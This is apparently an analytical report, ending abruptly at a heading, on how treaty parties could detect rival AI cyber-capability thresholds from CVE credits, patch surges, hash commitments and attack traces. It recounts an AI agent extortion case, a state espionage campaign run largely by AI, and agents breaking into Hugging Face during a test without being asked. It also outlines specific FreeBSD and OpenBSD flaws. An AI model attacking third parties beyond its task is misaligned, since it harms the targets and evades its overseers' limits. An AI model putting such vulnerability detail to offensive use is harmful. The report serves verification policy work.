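# Which AI Cyber Thresholds Rival States Could Observe Without Access to Each Other's Models

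## The three cyber thresholds and what an outside state can see

An AI cyber threshold is a stated level of hacking ability in an AI model. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Proposals for agreements between states would use them to decide when training must stop. Most of the discussion concerns three thresholds. Novice uplift is how much more an unskilled person can do in a cyberattack with an AI's help than without it. Expert-level discovery is an AI's ability to find previously unknown software vulnerabilities at the level of skilled researchers. An autonomous end-to-end attack is an intrusion that an AI carries out from reconnaissance to final objective without a human directing the steps.

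A state bound by such an agreement (a treaty party) needs a way to tell whether a rival has reached the level. It will rarely get to examine the rival's best model, but it can look for traces, meaning anything a capability leaves behind that an outsider can observe without access to the model. Examples include a flaw reported to a software maker and the logs of a company that an AI broke into. As evidence, traces range from strong to nearly worthless.

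### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the public record

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider make the system do something its owner never allowed. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that turns the mistake into control. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different work, and a researcher can spot one in an afternoon and then spend weeks failing to exploit it. Breaking into a well-defended ("hardened") system usually takes several exploits used in a row, called an exploit chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a chain built by Astra, a model the company was then preparing for release. It began when a browser opened an HTML file, broke out of the sandbox that should confine web pages, and ran commands on the underlying computer.

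A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no patch exists. It stops being a zero-day when the maker learns of it and releases a fix, although computers without the fix stay open to attack. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. An exploit for one of the other 360 is evidence of skill in attack but not in finding new vulnerabilities.

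The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities consists of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records. Each record gives an identifying number, a description and the affected product, and often credits the finder. Researchers who report flaws mostly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish only after a set period or a patch. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers and sent proposed patches. The catalogue therefore lists reported flaws after a delay, and it leaves out flaws that finders keep secret to use for spying.

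### An example of each threshold

The standard example of novice uplift is a 2025 case that the AI developer Anthropic uncovered. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways through which staff reach a company network from outside), got into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware that evaded detection and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The case doesn't show how much uplift the agent provided, because nobody observed the same person trying the same thing without it, using a search engine and the tools that criminals sell one another.

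In one example of expert-level discovery, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, called the code among the most hardened and scrutinised in the world at the start of 2026, and several generations of AI models had helped harden it further since. This example is better than most because some of the evidence comes from a second party. OpenAI counted the flaws, but Mozilla rated their severity and has shipped fixes for many of them.

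Autonomous end-to-end attack is the hardest threshold to illustrate with a clear example. The usual case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign it described in November 2025. AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, according to the figure Jackson and colleagues cite. This falls short of the definition, but the percentage doesn't measure how far short, because a human who does little of the work but picks the targets and approves each new stage is still directing the attack. An incident in July 2026 comes closer. While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack a third party.

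The three thresholds mark separate capabilities rather than successive levels of one. A model can greatly help a novice use old exploits against unpatched machines without discovering any new flaws, and an AI could also run a whole intrusion using only known ones. A model that finds hundreds of zero-days may be able to help novices but have no effect on them because they will never have access to it.

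### How developers word the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that company frameworks typically contain variations on two core thresholds: significant help to people with little cybersecurity expertise, and end-to-end attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker of escalation. Together these are the same three levels, but the companies' actual wordings, which the Forum collected as of January 2026, are much less uniform, and matching them to the three takes some interpretation.

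| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do, in paraphrase | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Discovery, with uplift above novice level |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day chains or large stealthy intrusions | Discovery or autonomous attack |
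| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift, for an attacker of unspecified skill |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best practice, fully automatically | Autonomous attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch | Discovery |
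| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully help a person of low to medium skill to mount highly disruptive attacks | Novice uplift |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or let an expert group carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Novice or expert uplift |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attack, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Discovery or autonomous attack |
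| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plan and execute novel attacks from a general goal | Discovery or autonomous attack |

OpenAI has declared a model to be over the higher of the two cyber levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits the company to safeguards as models improve. Neither level mentions novices, even though the Forum describes non-expert uplift as a core threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In practice, the difference between the levels is small. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that High includes working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which most people would already call expert-level discovery.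 Critical adds exploits of all severities, across many systems, without a human involved.

Different abilities can also qualify a model for either level, so the label alone doesn't show which ability a model has. When OpenAI declared on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it summarised the finding in terms of discovery and exploitation and published evidence of that kind: the browser chain, a second chain that took an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to full control, and two zero-days that the model found and used during a test built on other flaws. It did not describe a complete attack on an organisation's network, so a treaty party that took "Critical" to mean that Astra could run whole attacks by itself would have gone beyond what OpenAI had shown.

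Jackson and colleagues have several complaints about thresholds of this sort, two of which become more serious when the text moves from a company's policy into an agreement between rivals. The first is that nobody defines qualifiers such as "significant", "meaningful" and "reasonably". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must exercise judgement about what counts as significant uplift, and that there is little consensus on best practice in security. Two states could hold identical evidence and still disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened". The second is that, if each new model is compared with the AI already on the market, many small steps can add up to a dangerous level without any single step appearing to cross the threshold.

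Numerical thresholds would help, and a few exist. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity and then dropped the figure, but Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

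When Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, four Chinese developers had not published a framework. Zhipu AI and Minimax had promised one, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed a commitment to publish one. An observer of those companies therefore could not start from the developer's own definition. Existing definitions may also change. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, although the company still used the Critical label for GPT-6 Cyber in November.

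### Why a halt needs a crossing that others can observe

A capability-triggered halt is a rule that development stops when a model reaches a stated level of ability. The trigger is the condition in the agreement that sets off the halt. OpenAI already has such a rule for itself. If a model under development reaches Critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

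The Astra case gives some idea of how such a rule works when the developer is also the judge. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The company also paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and restarted its largest suspended run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The safeguards may have been sufficient, but OpenAI itself ran the tests, interpreted the results, and decided how much work to stop and when to restart it.

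A treaty party cannot rely entirely on its rival to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Stopping puts a party at a disadvantage if the other side continues, and a developer that has just reached the threshold has a motive to deny it. The party may miss a real crossing and keep to a halt that its rival has secretly abandoned, or it may allege a crossing that never happened and wreck a working agreement. An agreement could instead use the amount of computing power used in training as its trigger, which the Frontier Model Forum considers easier to measure, though more computing power does not always mean more risk. If the trigger is an ability, an outside state must be able to observe that ability, or at least enough evidence of it to justify asking questions.

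### What "without access" covers

Access here means being able to run the model or to inspect its parameters, test results or the machines used to train it. How much access a rival has depends on how the developer has released the model.

A rival has almost everything it needs to assess an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It can test the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, and can try to remove the safeguards. The results will still depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions, because a poor harness makes a strong model look weak.

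A foreign laboratory can pay for access to a public model like any other customer, but this gives only a partial view of the model's ability because the laboratory is also testing the developer's refusals and filters. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also noted that the exploit results it published for Astra came from a special access programme and did not reflect the default product. A buyer's test can therefore establish only a minimum level of ability. Finding a zero-day would prove that the model can do so, but a refusal would be evidence about the safeguards and only weak evidence about what the model could do without them.

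The hard case is an unreleased model, which only its developer or chosen partners use. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI gave its first warning on 7 August, and it remained so until 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). During those 27 days, a foreign government could not download the model or buy access to it. It knew the model might be Critical because OpenAI chose to say so the day after reaching that conclusion. Another company could have had the same model for four weeks, or for a year, without disclosing it.

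A state can learn about an unreleased model without having access to it. Axios reported that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and Hugging Face still noticed the break-in. The flaws GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox reached Mozilla before any customer had the model. A state can also use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, which need no permission from the other side. Stealing the model's parameters would also answer the question, but that counts as access to the model.

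### Four questions to ask of a trace

Whatever the outsider finds, its value for judging a threshold comes down to four things:

1. Does the capability leave this trace?
2. Does the trace point to AI rather than to skilled people?
3. Does it point to a particular developer or state?
4. Does it appear soon enough to act on?

The Firefox flaws do well on the first three, but mainly because OpenAI announced its part in finding them. A model that finds vulnerabilities leaves a public trail only if its owner reports them. A flaw looks much the same whoever found it, so the evidence that an AI was involved, and whose AI, came from OpenAI's announcement. Without it, Mozilla would have had 81 serious bug reports and could only have guessed whether an AI was behind them. The trace does poorly on timing because it became public in November, two months after OpenAI had released Astra, the model on which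 it built GPT-6 Cyber. Anyone who relied on the Firefox flaws to learn that OpenAI had a model of this class would have found out far too late to ask for a halt in its training.

Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but the group used Anthropic's own model, Claude. An investigator could have correctly traced the intrusion to China and then wrongly concluded that a Chinese developer had crossed the threshold. Governments that respond to intrusions mostly want to know who attacked. A halt on training binds whoever trains the model, so a treaty party also has to find out whose model the attacker used.

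Few traces will justify a clear yes to all four questions, so a treaty party needs a way to use those that justify only a "probably".

### How far a trace should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a trace is if the rival has crossed the threshold than if it has not. A trace with a ratio of 1 is useless, however alarming it looks, because it is equally likely either way. An analyst updates an estimate by writing it as odds and multiplying by the ratio.

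Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty party thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has reached expert-level discovery. It watches for a flood of newly reported vulnerabilities credited to the rival's AI. It estimates the probability of this at 0.4 if the rival has crossed the threshold, since many developers would keep quiet, and at 0.02 if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.02 = 20.

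Suppose there are 1,000 situations like this one. In 300 of them the rival has crossed the threshold, and a flood follows in 120 of those. In the other 700 it has not, but a flood still appears in 14 because of exaggeration or borrowed tools. That makes 134 situations with a flood, and the rival has crossed in 120 of them. Seeing a flood therefore raises the estimated probability that the rival has crossed from 30% to about 90%.

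No flood comes in the other 866 situations, and in 180 of them the rival has crossed the threshold. The estimate therefore drops from 30% to about 21%. Seeing a flood would nearly settle the matter, but its absence changes the estimate only a little because a rival that has crossed has only a 0.4 chance of producing one. The party should expect to see no flood whether or not the rival has crossed.

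Changing the invented probabilities, and keeping the 30% starting point, shows what drives the result.

| Probability of a flood if crossed | Probability if not crossed | Estimate after a flood | Estimate after no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 90% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 52% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% | 24% |

The absence of reports is reassuring only in the second row, where a crossing almost always leaves the trace. The third row applies when the developer is secretive, and there the absence of reports moves the party's estimate by only one point. The last row applies when capable models are on general sale. If the rival's researchers can find flaws with someone else's AI and credit their own, a flood of reports becomes fairly common even without a crossing, so it is much weaker evidence of one.

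An analyst can combine several traces by multiplying their ratios, but only if the traces are independent of each other given whether the threshold was crossed. Help Net Security and CNA both reported the 81 Firefox flaws from the same OpenAI announcement. Someone who counted the two articles as separate traces, each with the invented ratio of 20, would arrive at a probability of over 99% from one announcement. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for setting AI risk thresholds partly for this kind of reason. Such a network is a diagram of linked probabilities, and the analyst has to show in it which pieces of evidence depend on others.

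The same mistake is easier to make with silence, because each quiet month looks like new evidence. Suppose the probabilities in the first row applied to each month separately. A treaty party that treated twelve months without a flood as independent evidence would lower its estimate from 30% to roughly 0.1%. But if the rival decided at the start to report nothing its model found, all twelve quiet months follow from that one decision, and the estimate should stay near 21%, where it was after the first month.

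## Reading public vulnerability disclosures for signs of expert-level discovery

Public vulnerability records are the easiest evidence of expert-level discovery to collect, since anyone can search them without the developer's help. But they arrive late and cover only a small part of what a capable AI finds. Both problems can be measured for one developer, Anthropic, which publishes figures for each stage of its search for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The search is part of Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software use the model on their own code while Anthropic uses it on open-source projects.

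### From discovery to public record

The process starts with a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produces candidates, a process outsiders cannot observe. Anthropic puts a copy of the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and prompts it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, and runs the program to test them. Many copies work at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy filters out trivial reports.

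The next step is triage, in which people reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is and write a report. Six outside security firms help Anthropic with this, and it is still the slowest step. When Claude found its first flaw in Firefox, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it in turn before they filed it with Mozilla. By then, according to Anthropic, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

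The report then goes privately to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives them 90 days before Anthropic publishes, with 14 more if they are close to a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal their undisclosed findings within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting them.

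That clock starts when the maintainer receives the report. No deadline covers the time a flaw spends waiting for triage, so the delay between discovery and publication has no upper limit. The exceptions add more uncertainty. Patrick Garrity, who follows the project for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, complains that the policy promises details after a patch in one place and 45 days after a patch in another. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) identified ten findings that were past the 90-day mark in June but still hidden.

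The table gives the number of flaws at each of these steps. The counts come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 and cover only flaws in open-source code that the model or a human assessor rated high or critical.

| Step | What an outsider sees | Usual delay | Count on 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds a candidate | Nothing | None | 6,202 |
| People triage it | Nothing about the flaw | No limit | 1,752 assessed; 1,587 real; 1,094 confirmed as high or critical |
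| Maintainer receives a report | Nothing about the flaw | Starts the 90-day clock | About 530 |
| Maintainer releases a patch | Changed code | Two weeks on average, for those patched | 75 |
| Maintainer publishes an advisory, often with a CVE record | Product, description and often a credit | At the maintainer's discretion | 65 |
| Finder publishes technical details | How the flaw works | About 45 days after the patch | Not given |

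The timetable is long compared with the time a model spends unreleased. If OpenAI had reported a flaw on 7 August, the day it first warned that Astra might be Critical, these conventions would have allowed the technical details to stay private until 20 December, more than three months after Astra's release.

### How much of the search was visible

Assessors confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 findings they checked as high or critical, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found just under 3,900 serious flaws. Of those, 65 had a public advisory, so about 1.7% were publicly visible.

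Nearly all of the loss occurs at two steps, reporting and patching. Anthropic had reported about one in seven of the projected flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in seven of those it reported. Once a patch existed, an advisory usually followed (65 of 75). These counts are not strictly comparable, because the 530 reported flaws include some sent directly to maintainers who asked for them, and only the model had assessed how serious those were.

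The projection may well be too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. But even if the true number of serious flaws were half of Anthropic's projection, the visible share would still have been only 3.3%.

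Anthropic was unusually keen to be seen finding flaws. It was publicising the model and had promised a public account of the results. Even so, an observer who counted advisories would have missed about 98% of the flaws the model had found, because people could not check and fix them as quickly as the model found them.

The backlog kept growing after May. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the open-source search showed 37,966 candidates of all severities on 2 November, up from 23,019 in May. The number reported to maintainers rose from 1,596 to 5,087 over the same period, but the number unreported also grew, from about 21,400 to about 32,900, although some of those will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws, or 1.7% of the candidates. The May figure was also 1.7%, but the match is partly luck because the November figure uses a different base, unchecked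 candidates of every severity.

These totals also leave out most of what the partners found in their own products. By May, the partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in total, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs of all severities. Confidentiality agreements initially covered this work. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners had asked for the agreements and that Anthropic later adapted them so that important findings could be shared more widely.

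### Counting CVE credits

An outsider without access to Anthropic's dashboard would have to start from the CVE catalogue. In April 2026 VulnCheck searched every record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Thirty-five concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it, and 28 of those were for flaws in Firefox. VulnCheck could tie only one record, CVE-2026-4747, to Project Glasswing, although Anthropic was by then claiming to have found thousands of serious flaws.

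The one exception is the record of a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. It appeared on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a treaty party could have read it that day. The record credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", but Claude is the name of a family of models, some of which were already on sale, so the credit did not show that a new and much stronger one existed. The record became evidence about Mythos only on 7 April, when Anthropic explained which model had found the flaw.

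By 2 November the dashboard's totals were 230 CVE records for flaws found in the open-source search and 503 advisories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some flaws have both. Its list identified only about 95 of the CVE records, because the others were still within their disclosure window or awaiting publication. Only 11 of VulnCheck's 40 records are among those 95 or so, mainly because the dashboard's list leaves out the 28 Firefox records. The two lists together contain about 124 different records.

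A late-2026 equivalent of VulnCheck's "one tied to Glasswing" is harder to give because the dashboard pools Mythos Preview with other Claude models. All of its records come from Anthropic's own programme. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word that Claude models found these flaws, and they can't tell how many required Mythos.

The official lists have disagreed with each other too. Around the start of September, Garrity found 421 patched findings on the dashboard but 202 in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. One list had 70 CVE records and another had 82. Anthropic had been updating the pages rarely and in bulk, so poor bookkeeping may explain some of the differences. They would matter more if a treaty party were using the figures to decide whether a rival had passed a set number of discoveries.

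### Patches as a second trace

A software maker can keep quiet about a flaw, but it must send users changed code to fix it on their machines. In open-source projects, anyone can read the change. With closed software, an outsider can count the fixes listed in a release or compare the new program with the old one. Anthropic uses Claude to look for patches that maintainers shipped without an advisory, and a treaty party could run the same kind of search.

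For Firefox, this trace was much larger than the CVE count. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the browser received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and other April releases fixed a few dozen more. Mozilla groups internally discovered bugs into shared CVE records, so an observer counting records would have found only three for the internally discovered bugs in Firefox 150, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Some browser makers don't create CVE records for such bugs at all.

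The roughly twelvefold jump is hard to miss, but it is a poor measure of how much better the new model was. Anthropic compares the 271 flaws with those Mozilla found in Firefox 148 using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement, which puts the earlier figure at 22. Between the two releases, Mozilla also built its own harness, ran it on many machines in parallel and connected it to its system for sorting and fixing bugs. It found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 in that harness before it switched to Mythos. Mozilla credits both the models and its own better techniques for the change, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

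Other companies showed similar increases. Anthropic's May update reports that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches, that Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing for some time, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity entries in the whole CVE catalogue rose to more than 3.5 times its previous peak after the Mythos announcement.

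A company could modestly increase the number of patches it releases by hiring more researchers or clearing old bugs. A fivefold increase at several large companies in the same few months is much more likely if they have all acquired a powerful new tool. So patch volume is good evidence that somebody has an AI that finds flaws well, but here too only public statements showed whose AI it was.

The trace is also becoming less informative as good models go on sale. Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers in spring 2026, built on generally available models, and within three weeks customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. A surge of patches in a rival's domestic software could now mean that its companies had bought access to a commercial model. A surge would be more informative in a country whose companies could not buy such a model, or in the months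 before anyone sold one.

### What a credit proves about the finder

A credit normally reflects what the finder told the software's maker. VulnCheck warns that the organisations that create CVE records fill in the credits field differently. The Firefox records list seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Most of the records for wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, credit an outside firm "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". A search for AI credits would miss the most serious wolfSSL flaw, which allowed an attacker to forge security certificates. Its credit is to "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" and doesn't mention AI, although Anthropic attributes the discovery to Mythos Preview.

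Credit can also go to someone else. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and another company, AISLE, had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. The longer a finding waits for triage, the more likely it is that someone else will get the credit.

Even an honest and complete credit doesn't show how people and the model divided the work. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found almost all of its flaws without human help after the first prompt, but people still chose the programs, built the harness and checked the results. They also paid for many failed runs. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. The CVE entry for a flaw found this way could look the same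 as the entry for one that a researcher found by hand and asked an AI to write up.

It is harder to tell whether a weaker model could have found the same flaw. Several people have tried to find out, beginning with AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities and so has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models.

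The FreeBSD flaw was the simpler one. A function copies a credential from a network message into a fixed-size area of memory with 96 bytes left, without properly checking the credential's length. A long credential therefore overwrites the memory that follows. All eight models detected the flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

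The OpenBSD flaw takes more reasoning. When parts of a transmission go missing, the receiving computer reports which byte ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the holes. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. It also compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong result if they are about two billion apart. An attacker could therefore report a start that appeared to lie both below the only hole and above everything already acknowledged. OpenBSD would delete the hole, try to attach a new one to the now-empty list, and crash. One of the eight models recovered the full chain, another recovered part of it, and a third declared the code robust.

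Fort's first result looks less impressive after a test that a reader suggested. He gave six of the models both the original FreeBSD function and the patched one, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but only one cleared the patched version in all three runs. Three models called the patched code vulnerable every time, so their alarms did not help distinguish it from the flawed code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objects that the models had received the right piece of code and hints about what to look for. Fort concedes that the experiment did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves.

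Later attempts gave the models less help. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, ran the scanner over about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the flaw. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports findings like Anthropic's using ordinary commercial models in an open-source harness.

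These attempts make it hard to treat any single discovery as proof of a frontier model, but they are weaker evidence that small models can match Mythos overall. Looking for a flaw is easier when you know that one exists, and none of the attempts produced thousands of findings with a share of real flaws comparable to Mythos's. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the flaw, a problem that will get worse with time. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos refer to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit some older Linux flaws.

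AISLE's record makes it harder to judge a developer's models by the number of vulnerabilities it discloses. Fort reports that AISLE has over 180 CVE records across more than 30 projects, from a system that runs on models from Anthropic and a range of other developers. In FreeBSD, AISLE counts three spring advisories credited to itself and three credited to Carlini and Claude. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a public tracker at UC Berkeley ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories, ahead of Anthropic and Google. A treaty party that ranked developers by credits would therefore put AISLE near the top for how well it uses models.

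Such a company may well have reached expert-level discovery, which is a capability of the AI together with its harness. Its credits still wouldn't show that anyone in its country had trained a model worth halting. More useful signs of such a model are sustained volume in heavily examined software, a high acceptance rate among maintainers, and subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD, all appearing before any model on sale could produce them. Even these signs are evidence only of discovery. Mozilla, for instance, rates most flaws by the kind of crash they cause and generally doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use them.

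### Hashes of undisclosed findings

Anthropic partly remedies the delay by publishing cryptographic hashes of findings it is not ready to disclose. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. Anyone with the document can quickly compute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a second document that gives the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string today and the document months later, and outsiders can check that the two match.

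Carlini and colleagues published the first of these commitments in their 7 April post, covering browser exploits, flaws in cryptography libraries and other unpatched findings. Anthropic has since moved to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how to check an entry. Each entry is the hash of a structured document with the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the code that demonstrates it. Before the maintainer hears of the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and a date. After the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document.

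A match proves that the developer possessed that exact document by the time the hash became public. If a rival revealed a thousand serious flaws in December and the hashes had been public since June, a treaty party would know that the rival already had them in June, even if the patches and CVE records were all from the autumn. The party would have to rely on its own saved copies of the page, because the commitment dates on Anthropic's ledger come from the company's records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published or even computed.

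The proof doesn't show how the flaw was found. The document has a field for the time of discovery, but the developer fills it in. The listed fields don't include the model that found the flaw or the amount of human help. A company could buy a zero-day from a skilled researcher, write it up in the same format and publish a valid hash.

An unrevealed hash proves even less, since the file behind it could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic also marks some entries as withdrawn, and if it does so before revealing them, outsiders never see the contents. Around the start of September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. The withdrawals aren't in themselves a sign of bluffing, because Anthropic can withdraw an entry after a simple edit or because the flaw was already known. But a developer trying to look more capable than it is could list thousands of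 blank documents and quietly withdraw them, so an observer should count only entries whose contents have been published and checked.

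## Estimating what a rival discovers and keeps secret

Credits, patch counts and hashes are useful when the finder wants people to know what it has found. A state that spies through software wants to keep its discoveries secret, so if it gets a model's discoveries first, few of them may become public. A treaty party then has to estimate the hidden discoveries from what others find and from attacks.

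### Why states withhold flaws

A secret flaw is valuable to an intelligence service because nobody can patch it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, the service starts to lose access. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* quotes research from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, on how the choice to disclose a flaw also depends on whether a rival knows about it. Disclosing a flaw that the rival doesn't know about lets the rival repair its systems while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve, but withholding one it already knows about leaves the withholding state's citizens open to attack.

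The choice therefore depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if such rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose any flaw held by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service.

Those officials work under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several US agencies jointly decide what to do with flaws the government knows about. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) describes how they review the most severe flaws case by case and either keep them for offensive use or tell the maker. Outsiders don't know how many flaws they keep.

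The VEP doesn't require private companies to tell the government about the flaws they find. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes American reporting as voluntary, with researchers choosing whom to tell and when. An American AI developer could report a thousand flaws to software makers without involving the government. It could also share them with an agency first, and outsiders might never find out. Scott and colleagues note that public documents contain little about how the government handles flaws it learns of through information-sharing arrangements.

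A state that stockpiles secret software flaws has to keep replacing them, because any update might remove one. Minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. The range is wide because nobody can be sure how long the flaws will last. A model that finds flaws cheaply would be very useful to such a state, even if the state never disclosed any of them.

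### China's 48-hour rule

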